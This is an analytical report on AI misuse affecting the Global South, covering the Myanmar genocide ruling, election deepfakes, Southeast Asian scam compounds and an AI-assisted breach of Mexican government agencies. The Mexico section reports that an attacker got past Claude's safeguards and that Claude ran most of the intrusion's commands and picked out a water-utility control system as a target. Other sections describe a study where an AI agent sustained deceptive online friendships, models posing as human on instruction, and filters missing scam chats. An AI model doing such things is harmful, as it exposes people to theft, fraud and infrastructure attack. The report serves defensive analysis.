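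On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has held a state responsible for committing genocide. It accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths but did not fix the total, according to the law firm Aceris Law's summary, *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). About 815,000 Rohingya had lived in northern Rakhine. By that estimate, the army killed at least about one in eighty of them, and it drove most of the others out of the country.

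To find genocide, the judges had to be satisfied that Myanmar intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group, at least in substantial part, and that no other aim could reasonably explain what its forces did. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents. WKNO's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports the judges' response that burning villages, sexual violence and killing children did not fit that purpose. The six dissenters doubted that the evidence of intent met the convention's standard, according to Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict*. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and pointed to the split vote. Its president, Min Aung Hlaing, commanded the army in 2017, and Facebook banned him in 2018.

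The court found that the military had organised a coordinated network on Facebook that presented the Rohingya as a threat and promoted hostility towards them, and it weighed this as part of the evidence of intent. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the state had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat" and so contributed to a climate in which a group could become a target for destruction.

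But Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges rejected The Gambia's further claim that Myanmar had openly and directly incited private citizens to take part in genocide. They did find that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals who acted alongside its forces. For incitement, as for genocide itself, they required "fully conclusive" evidence. Their rejection of the claim doesn't mean that the posts had no effect, because incitement to genocide is an offence even if nobody acts on it, and a court can rule on it without working out how many people a post influenced.

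The court also did not rule on Facebook, because only states can be parties to its cases. The judgment concerns Myanmar's responsibility as a state and does not find that an algorithm caused a genocide. It does strengthen the factual record that a government ran a covert propaganda network on an American platform while preparing or carrying out mass killing.

The Gambia's lawyers had trouble getting the evidence for this. Facebook deleted many of the military's accounts and pages in 2018, which stopped them from spreading more hatred but also removed their posts from public view. The Gambia went to an American court for the data, and Facebook resisted, citing American privacy law. Investigators of a future case would face the same problem with a chatbot company's logs, except that the public would never have seen the conversations.

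### From the feed to the chatbot

This kind of neglect can recur with generative AI. A company can again gain millions of users in a country before it employs anyone who reads their language, and current models' safeguards still have gaps outside English. Local groups may again send warnings to an office where no one is responsible for their country. The day before the ruling, Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called on digital platforms not to repeat the failures that had enabled hatred of the Rohingya.

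Chatbots spread harm differently from Facebook, though. A chatbot answers one person at a time. If it tells a user in Yangon that the Rohingya are invaders, making the user angry does not bring the answer to more people. Other people see it only if the user posts or forwards it, and then it spreads through the same feeds and messaging apps as any other text.

Image generators and chatbots mainly reduce the labor needed to make propaganda. That labor was no obstacle for Myanmar's army, which could assign hundreds of people to the work. Smaller groups, such as a militia or a circle of extremist monks, have no such staff, but generative tools could let a handful of people produce a similar amount in several languages. They would still need an audience, which chatbots do not supply. The army's operators spent years building theirs through celebrity pages.

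A chatbot could also do harm with no propagandist involved. A model trained mostly on hostile text about a minority may give millions of users similarly slanted answers, with no post for a monitor to find. In Myanmar, outsiders could read the public pages and count the slurs, and they learned of the September 2017 rumours because recipients showed the messages to others. A person who gets a hateful answer from a chatbot has less reason to show it to anybody, and may not recognise it as hateful. Private conversations with a chatbot spread harm more slowly than a ranked feed, but they also hide it from the groups that gave the warnings in Myanmar.

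The two technologies can also work together, since people post what they generate with AI and companies build chatbots into social networks. Ranking would then promote synthetic images as it promoted Wirathu's video. Anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook still surge with every development in the court case, according to DVB, a Burmese news outlet.

### Deepfakes and elections

Many people expected synthetic media to do its first serious political damage in elections. The year 2024 was a good test because about half the world's population lived in countries that held elections that year. Recorded Future, a security company, counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024 (*Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes*, 2024). Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024.

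The count, about two per country in a year, is lower than the warnings had led people to expect. About 27% of the deepfakes served scams, for example by using a politician's face to advertise a fake investment, and only about 16% served electioneering. The true number is certainly higher, because the analysts could count only the cases that somebody had noticed and identified as fake. The count therefore overrepresents countries with active fact-checkers and languages that the analysts could search. It also doesn't measure how many people saw each fake or whether any of them voted differently.

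*How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages, meaning ones that people had forwarded many times. They came from several hundred users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh who had agreed to share their messages in the months before the general election. About two dozen of the viral messages, or roughly 1%, contained anything made with generative AI. WhatsApp has no ranked feed and outsiders cannot normally read its groups, so this sample covers private spread that a public count of deepfakes misses.

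The sample comes from one state, and Garimella and Chauchard collected it before the campaign peaked. In December 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, including those in India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. Meta has an obvious interest in a low number, and fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post. Still, two quite different methods gave similar results, and neither result supports the fear that synthetic media would overwhelm elections in the Global South.

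This is partly because misleading people was already easy. Someone who wants to inflame voters can put a false caption on an old video, and campaigns in India did this long before they could generate new ones with AI. These figures are also about two years old. Image and voice generators have improved a good deal since then, so the 2024 results are good evidence about that year but weaker evidence about an election held with today's tools.

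Elections may also be a poor guide to how deepfakes would affect a crisis like Myanmar's. Voters have weeks to hear a denial, and most have made up their minds anyway. In September 2017, rumours spread that people's neighbours would attack them on a particular date, and many had only a day or two to decide whether to believe it. Those rumours were plain text, and a forged video of an attack already under way might have convinced more people. We can't estimate how many more from studies of how often deepfakes appear in election campaigns.

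## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are the main case of misuse that crosses borders (the origin route). The gangs that run them target people with phones almost anywhere, whereas Myanmar's army used Facebook against people inside the country. The compounds' workers now use AI daily, but the industry was making billions before they did, so it is hard to say how much AI has added to the damage.

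### The compounds and their workers

Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin run the scam business, according to The Business Times' *Crime gangs snare more than US$88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reports that 74% of the compounds are in the Mekong region, based on satellite images. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes some of them as walled towns of over 500 acres with armed guards, supermarkets and casinos. Other gangs work from a single apartment.

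At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these scam operations, according to estimates that OHCHR considers credible. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that UNODC, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, has since found workers from at least 80 countries and territories. Recruiters lied to most of the workers about the job or the conditions. Survivors described managers who took their passports, made them work 16 hours or more a day and tortured low-performing teams in front of the others. OHCHR itself interviewed only 19 victims, too few to show how common each abuse is, but independent investigations have found the same pattern.

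One Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract requiring him to bring in $200,000, or about $133,000 a year. OHCHR also cites an estimate that the Mekong industry is worth more than $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. The match is partly luck, because the two estimates don't cover quite the same area, but it suggests both are at least plausible.

The compounds could not operate for long without protection. Survivors told OHCHR that police officers came into the compounds to collect payments, and that managers hid workers before raids after being warned. The United States has imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, an armed group in Myanmar, and on people linked to Cambodia's Prince Holding Group. It also indicted the businessman Chen Zhi and seized 127,000 bitcoins, then worth $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested Chen and sent him to China.

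### From a wrong number to a fake investment

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the fraud itself. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The study concerns "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. It divides the process into three stages.

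In the "hook", a worker sends many opening messages, such as a text apparently meant for someone else. Anyone who answers gets friendly questions about their job, family, city and investment experience. The gang drops people who seem poor or suspicious and moves the rest to an encrypted app, away from the social network's moderators.

During the "line", the worker writes to the victim every day, posing as someone attractive and well off. One survivor played a businesswoman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it. The worker gradually brings up investing as something the character is good at.

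A senior specialist takes over for the "sinker". The victim opens an account on a fake trading site, which a gang can buy for a little over $200. The account shows early profits, and some victims can withdraw money at first. The victim then makes larger deposits, but when they try to withdraw them, the site requires fees or shows an error. The gang moves the money through other people's bank accounts into cryptocurrency, then uses informal brokers to get it back into ordinary banks.

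In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Nearly all of that work is typing from a script, which a language model can do.

### What AI does in the compounds

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned reaching it through VPNs. The researchers found these people mainly through charities and survivor networks, so the sample is not random, but it would have to be very unusual for such a unanimous result to be misleading.

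Workers used AI to make rough drafts sound like an upper-class professional and to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish or Italian. They also had ChatGPT draft replies based on the victim's latest messages. For the occasional video call, they used software that put another face over their own. A few operations were testing AI-written greetings or having one worker run several AI-assisted chats at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

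Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. (A downloaded model, such as one of DeepSeek's, would not have that drawback if the gang ran it on its own computers, and no company could see the conversations.)

The remaining parts of the business depend less on text. OHCHR reports that gangs use AI to find people in financial trouble on social media and target them with false job offers. But people still have to get the recruits across a border, often with an immigration official's help, and stop them from leaving. OHCHR also lists money laundering among the uses of AI but gives no details, and the most important laundering services are older. Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian online marketplace where criminals could buy fraud tools and launder money, handled an estimated $24 billion in four years, according to OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime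 in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*. UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, and AI does not replace the protection that gangs get by bribing police.

AI translation has not replaced human linguists. The Straits Times' *Online scam losses in Asia-Pacific region up to $147 billion in 2025* (in Singapore dollars) reports that AI tools have made new audiences easier to reach, but the gangs still advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other European languages. The gangs may need these speakers for phone calls or to catch the AI's mistakes.

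### A week on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the "line" stage alone. They recruited volunteers, mostly from around a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. The volunteers did not know that one partner was human and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Software split the agent's replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and kept it offline at night. On the last day, both partners tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

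Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished. The AI persuaded 46% of those 22 (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more on a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

The compliance result is less certain than the percentages suggest. All 22 people received both requests; ten complied with the AI partner and four with the human partner. An exact test for paired answers finds this difference significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

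The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, where the gang forces them to work, a desperate reason to succeed. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. However, both models are old, and their successors are considerably more capable. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week at least as well as a beginner, but it can't show that the AI would steal more money.

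After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since hardly anyone had stayed suspicious through the week. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed some difference between the partners. If so, a warning that a new online friend may be a machine could help some people before they are scammed.

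### What the companies can see

Safeguards that look for harmful requests are badly suited to this fraud. A scammer's request for a warmer translation of "Did you sleep well?" contains nothing harmful in any language, so making safeguards work as well in other languages as they do in English would not help here.

Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 2% of the conversations, each time for something innocent. It had caught 97.6% of a set of fake tax scams, which contain obvious threats. The other two filters, which were designed mainly to catch abuse, did no better. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept pretending to be human every time the researchers asked, because they had been instructed to.

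An AI company can notice that one account is courting dozens of strangers, or act on a tip from someone who sees another part of the scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) adds that the gang used ChatGPT for internal operations, and that OpenAI found signs of trafficked workers in some of the compounds. This evidence could help people trying to free those workers.

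Earlier cases show how the gangs' methods are changing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company had banned were adding AI to their existing routines and had not built new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, described a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young Indonesian men and used both workers typing into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. That is closer to automation than anything the insiders described for the "line" stage, though it is only one case.

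OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as criminals do to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Even if true, this is a weak defence, because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and one person checking a text message does not offset a scam worker with thirty victims. The company has also found criminals using several models at once, so a ban from one service may do little to stop them.

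### How much of the money is due to AI

The loss estimates that people quote together measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $18–38 billion | Victims' losses in the region, 2023 | The Straits Times |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | Victims' losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Koroleva |
| $43.8 billion a year | Value of the scam industry in the Mekong region | OHCHR |
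| About $64 billion a year | Profits of scam operations worldwide | OHCHR |

The first two estimates come from UNODC. They exclude victims in America and Europe but include some scams with no connection to a compound. The Straits Times reports that losses at least tripled in two years. But the lowest estimate for 2025 is only 2.3 times the highest for 2023, and the 2023 estimate covered only East and Southeast Asia. Australia and New Zealand, which the 2025 estimate adds, have too few people to explain most of the increase, so losses very probably rose a great deal.

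The timing is suggestive because insiders said language models became their main writing tool in 2024. UNODC had also noticed a growing number of AI services in criminal markets. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) reports a 600% rise in deepfake-related content in those markets. However, that rise may have started from a very small number, and an advertisement for a face-swapping tool doesn't show that anyone used it for fraud.

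UNODC has not estimated the share of losses due to AI, and it seems that nobody else has either. A gang's takings can be written as

workers × people contacted per worker × share who pay × average payment.

AI probably raises the second and third terms. The first depends on trafficking, and the last depends on how convincing the fake trading site is and how easily victims can buy cryptocurrency. If each term rose by a third, the compounds' revenue would more than triple, and AI might account for half of that growth or much less.

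Two tests would give better evidence of AI's role than total losses do. Researchers could check whether losses have risen fastest in countries such as Hungary or Finland, whose languages few trafficked workers speak, as they should have if AI translation matters a lot. They could also check whether a gang's cryptocurrency income falls after an AI company bans its accounts.

Police pressure also affects the trend, but its effect is equally hard to measure. In February 2026 a Cambodian minister said that a crackdown had halved scam activity since the start of the year and that the state would control all remaining operations by April. The Straits Times' *Cambodia claims its crackdown has halved online scam activity* (2026) notes that he did not explain how he got the figure. Amnesty International then counted 86 compounds operating in Cambodia as of April, up from 53 a year earlier, according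 to South China Morning Post's *Cambodia's 'performative' crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect more thorough searching, or large compounds splitting into smaller ones, but it is still hard to reconcile with the minister's claim.

### Mobile money in East Africa

AI-assisted fraud can hurt people in the Global South as well as Americans and Europeans, who are obvious targets because they have money. In Kenya and its neighbours, many people keep and send money through a phone account instead of a bank. In a familiar scam, a fraudster sends someone a fake confirmation that a payment has arrived, then calls to ask for the "mistaken" payment back, and the victim sends the fraudster their own money.

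The scam works only if the fake receipt matches the real service's wording and the caller sounds local. A model that writes good Swahili could help with both, and with replies to a victim who hesitates. Its filters may miss the fraud because a fake receipt contains no threat or insult, and because many filters are weak in African languages, as Azime and colleagues found.

AI probably adds less to this fraud than to romance-baiting, because a thief in Nairobi already speaks the language and can copy the wording from a receipt on his own phone. AI would make a larger difference to outsiders who do not speak Swahili, and they seem to be moving closer. UNODC says some gangs have moved from Myanmar and Laos to parts of Africa, and that people who leave the compounds have taken their skills to criminal networks there. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam networks that the company believes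 were in Nigeria as well as in Cambodia and Myanmar.

UNODC's totals for Asia and the Pacific include none of these African losses. Even a full count in dollars would understate the harm, because a $50 theft can take a month's food from one family and be a minor nuisance to another. It is also unclear who would notice the harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel that the General Assembly set up, says that the expertise and language data needed to evaluate models are concentrated where companies build AI. A Kenyan mobile-money company would know the local frauds far better than a laboratory in California, but it can't test a model's filters properly without the developer's help.

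### Is this a catastrophic risk?

The UN panel lists fraud among the malicious uses of advanced AI that novices might carry out, and gives these as an example of how the gap between capability and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Present-day scams fall well short of catastrophe. Even losses of $114 billion would equal only about 0.6% of China's GDP, and the victims are spread over a region that also includes Japan, South Korea and Australia. Fraud also mostly moves wealth from victims to criminals rather than destroying it as a war or a pandemic does. The harm to victims and to the workers in the compounds is still serious.

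The danger to the host countries is more serious. The estimated $43.8 billion equals roughly a third of the combined GDP of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Gangs with that much money can bribe officials and pay armed groups, and they can use the same premises for other crimes. When the latest report came out, UNODC researcher Inshik Sim described "a huge jump in AI-generated child sexual images" (Fortune, 2026). A state that depends on such income is unlikely to cooperate when another country traces a cyberattack to its territory, so the compounds also make cyberattacks harder to respond to.

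Fraud is a useful guide to how AI misuse might grow in some other crimes, but not all. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, and within about two years every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked was using it daily. Criminals who already have staff, customers and a way to launder money can adopt a new model almost as fast as a legitimate company can. That should apply to extortion and propaganda too. In all of these, a failed attempt matters little, since a scammer whom 99 people ignore can live off the hundredth. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't fail so often with so little consequence, and has to get many difficult physical steps right. The spread of AI through the compounds is therefore weak evidence about that risk.

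UNODC expects gangs to adopt AI agents that can find victims, talk to them and help launder cryptocurrency with less supervision. If agents become cheaper than trafficked workers, fewer people may be imprisoned in compounds, but police would also lose their most visible target. A gang with a dozen managers and a rented server could operate from almost any country where it could launder the money and pay for protection. More of the fraud might then come from places far from the Mekong, including rich countries.

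## The breach of Mexican government systems

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker appears to have used a chatbot to do most of the technical work of breaking into Mexican public bodies and copying their records. Fraud gangs, by contrast, use chatbots mainly to write. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, who may have been in Mexico or abroad, so the case is poor evidence about where misuse starts. It is better evidence about the capacity to respond to misuse, because a foreign company found the intrusion and several of the reported victims denied it had happened.

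### What Gambit found

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced its findings on 25 February 2026. Its researchers had been looking for traces that hackers leave in public view, according to *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by the Los Angeles Times. One of the traces they found contained long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Because the discovery depended on the attacker's carelessness, a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

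Gambit reported that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' credentials, civil registry files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The affected bodies it named were the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Other counts of the affected bodies differ slightly. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports ten government agencies and a financial institution, while SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports nine agencies.

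The 195 million records presumably include companies, duplicates and people who have died, since Mexico has only about 130 million people. Even if the attacker took nothing else, 150 gigabytes would average less than 800 bytes per record, or a few lines of text, though compressed files could hold somewhat more. That is enough space for a name, an address and a tax number, which is enough to impersonate someone, but not for a tax return.

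Claude warned the attacker about malicious intent early on, and it still refused some requests after the attacker got past its safeguards. But it also ran thousands of commands on government networks. SC Media reports that it carried out about 75% of the remote commands in the attack. The attacker wrote in Spanish, but nothing suggests that the language helped. There is plenty of Spanish training data, and Claude recognised the danger in the Spanish requests.

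Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. It said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt such activity. If Anthropic acted only after hearing from Gambit, as this account implies, its own monitoring had missed weeks of misuse against a national government.

OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to the attacker, but said its tools had refused to help. The industrial security company Dragos helped Gambit with the investigation, and reported in *AI in the Breach* that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written it up in Spanish. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, but both claims could be partly right. A model may refuse to attack a server and still sort a table of names, because nothing in the table shows that it was stolen.

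Dragos focused on the water utility and examined more than 350 files from the intrusion. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude then found a system connected to the equipment that runs the water supply and flagged it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. The attempt to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

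According to Dragos, the methods were already public, and current models offer no new abilities against industrial machinery. AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. Work on the attacker's tools that would normally take days or weeks took hours, and Claude supplied the industrial knowledge the attacker seemed to lack.

### What the agencies denied

N+'s *SAT Rechaza Ciberataque Con IA* reports that the tax authority said it had examined the operating logs of the relevant systems and found no illegitimate access or unusual behaviour. It made this statement on the day Bloomberg published. Unless the review had started when reporters first asked for comment, it lasted only a few hours, a short time to rule out an intrusion that supposedly began in December. The logs may also be unreliable. In a transcript that Gambit supplied, the attacker told Claude to delete them, and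 Claude objected.

The electoral institute also denied any breach, after checks by two of its departments. It said the claims came only from a private security firm and that no verifiable technical evidence was public, according to N+'s *¿Hubo Hackeo Masivo al SAT e INE con Chatbot de Inteligencia Artificial?* (2026). This objection was fair in February. Gambit stood to gain from publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day as its findings. But Gambit published a detailed report in April, and Dragos, which has its own reputation to protect, examined part of the material.

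The other responses are weak rebuttals. Monterrey's utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026, so both statements could be true. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems and said that only federal networks were affected, which contradicts the federal tax authority. The governments of Michoacán, Tamaulipas and the State of Mexico did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The national digital agency would not comment on the breaches, though Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating break-ins at various public institutions. Nobody has established whether those break-ins were part of the same breaches.

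It is very likely that an attacker used Claude against Mexican public bodies, because Anthropic admitted it against its own interest. The evidence for the break-in at the water utility is also strong. The amount of data taken from the tax authority and the electoral institute is less certain, because the evidence is mostly Gambit's reading of material the attacker left behind.

An intruder with a valid password can look like an employee. TV Azteca reports that after an earlier leak from federal, state and party bodies, the digital agency acknowledged that some of the access had come through valid usernames and passwords. Some of the systems were over 20 years old, and private contractors ran others and maintained them poorly. That leak may have had nothing to do with Gambit's attacker. But if the tax authority had similar weaknesses, its staff could have checked the logs in good faith and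 seen nothing wrong.

### The first days of an attack

The World Bank (2025) compares computer security incident response teams to firefighters, but a national team usually doesn't own the affected systems. It advises and coordinates the ministries, utilities and companies that do.

When a report comes in, the team first checks whether it is true. It copies logs and the contents of affected machines before anyone wipes or restarts them, because later steps depend on that evidence. It then tries to shut the intruder out by disconnecting machines and cancelling stolen passwords. Doing this one machine at a time can fail, since an intruder who loses one account may use another. Meanwhile, analysts work out how the attacker got in, what left the network and where else the stolen credentials might work. The team can safely rebuild systems from clean copies only after this work is done.

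The team also warns other organizations, which might have made the largest difference in Mexico. According to Gambit, the attacker started with the tax authority in December and asked Claude where else to find government identities, so at least some of the later targets may have been opportunistic. Monterrey's utility lost control of its office network in January. If the tax authority had promptly told others what to look for, the utility would have had a few weeks to prepare. But the tax authority had not detected the intrusion, so it could not warn anyone.

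A country's response speed matters more when the attacker has AI. Suppose an intruder working by hand copies one government system a week, and one working with AI copies one a day. A country that takes four weeks to shut the intruder out loses four systems to the first and 28 to the second. A country that takes two days loses at most one to the first and two to the second. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would eventually run out of systems worth copying, but the slow country's disadvantage grows with the attacker's speed even if its defences don't change.

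Some of this damage can't be repaired. Ransomware victims can rebuild their systems, as Costa Rica eventually did, but nobody can retrieve a tax record once it has been copied. In a data theft, a response team provides most of its value in the first days.

### Five hundred teams, six countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that this capacity is unevenly distributed. High-income countries host more than 500 incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association.

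The comparison counts teams in one half and countries in the other. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, shortened it to 500 teams against six when he spoke to reporters in November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A low-income country with two member teams would count once in the original but should count twice in his version. The figures also appear to be about two years old, since the World Bank credits them to a 2024 publication, probably its own *Digital First Responders* (2024), a guide to the work, cost and staffing of such teams.

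Population explains only part of the gap. Low-income countries have roughly half as many people as high-income ones, so even if each of the six had just one team, the ratio per person would still be about 40 to one, compared with more than 80 to one before adjusting for population.

The count of FIRST members also ignores each team's size and purpose. Many members are the security teams of banks, technology companies and universities, which protect their own networks and would not help a hospital across town. A rich country with forty teams therefore does not have forty times the protection of a country with one. A member team in a poor country might have four analysts or a hundred, but it counts as one team either way. The count also leaves out teams that work well but never joined. Joining takes money and the support of existing members, so the count partly measures how well connected teams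 are. Those connections are useful, though, because an attack often runs through servers abroad and a team needs to know whom to call there.

Another measure avoids some of these problems. World Bank specialists say only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional response team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be about five of the roughly 25 low-income countries, close to the six with FIRST members. This suggests that the small number is real and not just a result of membership rules.

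The comparison's most serious omission is middle-income countries. It leaves out Mexico, which is upper-middle-income, India, which is lower-middle-income, and most people in the Global South. Mexico has a national response team, but the breach still seems to have gone on for weeks. Cybersecurity spending may be a better guide to Mexico's position. MEA Tech Watch puts it at around $1 per person a year in countries such as India and Mexico, compared with $30 in the United States and Canada. For Mexico, that comes to about $130 million a year to protect the whole country, including thousands of public bodies. Salaries are lower there, but much of the software costs the same everywhere.

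Countries can build national teams fairly quickly when someone funds them. The World Bank supported 64 countries in this kind of work between 2014 and 2024. In Ghana, it helped set up a national team and a cybersecurity authority, and people have used the contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. This shows that people knew whom to contact, but not how many of them got help. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic. Only Sierra Leone is a low-income country, so at most one of the four could change the count of six.

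### Who gets the strongest defensive tools

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest cyber capabilities to selected organisations. According to the World Bank, Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking, reportedly found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major web browser tested and in Linux, the free operating system on which much of modern computing runs. A defender could use such a model to find and fix flaws, but an attacker could use it to break in. The model's output is much the same in both cases, and so is the request, since an attacker can claim to be testing a system with its owner's permission. Checking who the customer is therefore works better than judging how the request is worded.

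The attacker used models that any customer could buy, so restrictions on the strongest models would not have prevented the breach. Such restrictions may still prevent worse breaches.

Whether a country loses much by lacking access to strong AI models depends on whose software it runs. SQLite, a small database program, is inside virtually all operating systems, including those of phones. When a Google AI tool called Big Sleep found flaws in it, one correction could protect phones in both Lagos and Los Angeles. An organisation in California that uses a strong model to find flaws in widely used software therefore helps everyone who runs that software, including a ministry in Kenya without access to such a model.

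This doesn't help with software that only one country uses. A tax portal that a contractor wrote for one government twenty years ago will not be on any American company's list, and the company would need permission to examine it. The government itself, or somebody it trusts, needs the tool. Public bodies with a lot of old custom software therefore lose the most from restricted access, and they often have the least chance of being selected for it.

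Even for shared software, the benefit reaches some users late. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. The World Bank says AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown flaw and write code that exploits it from days to as little as a few minutes. Users who install the patch right away are safer, but an office that updates its computers twice a year may be in more danger than before, because few people knew about the flaw until it was fixed. An AI that finds thousands of flaws could widen the security gap between users who update quickly and those who don't.

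Access is arguably not the main problem. Dragos found that the attack relied on familiar weaknesses, and that organisations without basic controls are most at risk from AI-assisted intruders. A model that discovers unknown flaws in Linux is of little use to an office that has not cancelled former employees' passwords, because it would produce a long list of further problems for staff who can't deal with the present ones. Mexico would probably have gained more from better control of passwords and closer monitoring of its networks than from a place on either company's access list.

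That argument is strong for the weakest organisations but weaker for more capable ones. A large Brazilian bank or India's payment system has engineers who could use a restricted model now, and a failure at either would affect a great many people. The companies could reach such operators through national response teams, which already handle secret information about flaws before corrections are public. But if access required membership of FIRST, all but six low-income countries would be left out again. Gill made a broader complaint, that many countries lack the capacity to test models that others have developed or to prepare for cybersecurity breaches, while "the risk can travel anywhere".

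### How a breach crosses a border

Gill's claim is right in general, but the Mexican breach is not an example of it. There is no public evidence that the intrusion spread to systems in another country.

In the closest documented case from the same months, hackers used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. Amazon's researchers discovered the breaches. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the firewalls were of one make and stood in more than 55 countries. The damage came through shared software and did not spread from one country to the next. The hackers could attack a badly configured firewall in Germany as directly as one in Ghana, so poor defences in Ghana would have worsened Ghana's losses without affecting Germany's.

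To spread from one country to another, an attack needs a connection that the attacker can follow. This has happened in at least two older cases, neither involving AI. In 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and used its authority to move money from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and $81 million ended up in the Philippines. In 2017, attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which customers installed automatically. The software got into the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and crippled several, including the Danish shipping line Maersk.

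Mexico has many such links, and Recorded Future (2026) says the country's deep integration with American supply chains makes it attractive to state-sponsored hackers. A factory in Monterrey may have a direct connection to its customer's ordering system in Texas, and a hacker who got into the factory's network could try to use it. This is a plausible reason to attack Mexico, but the attacker Gambit described went after government records and is not known to have tried to use such links.

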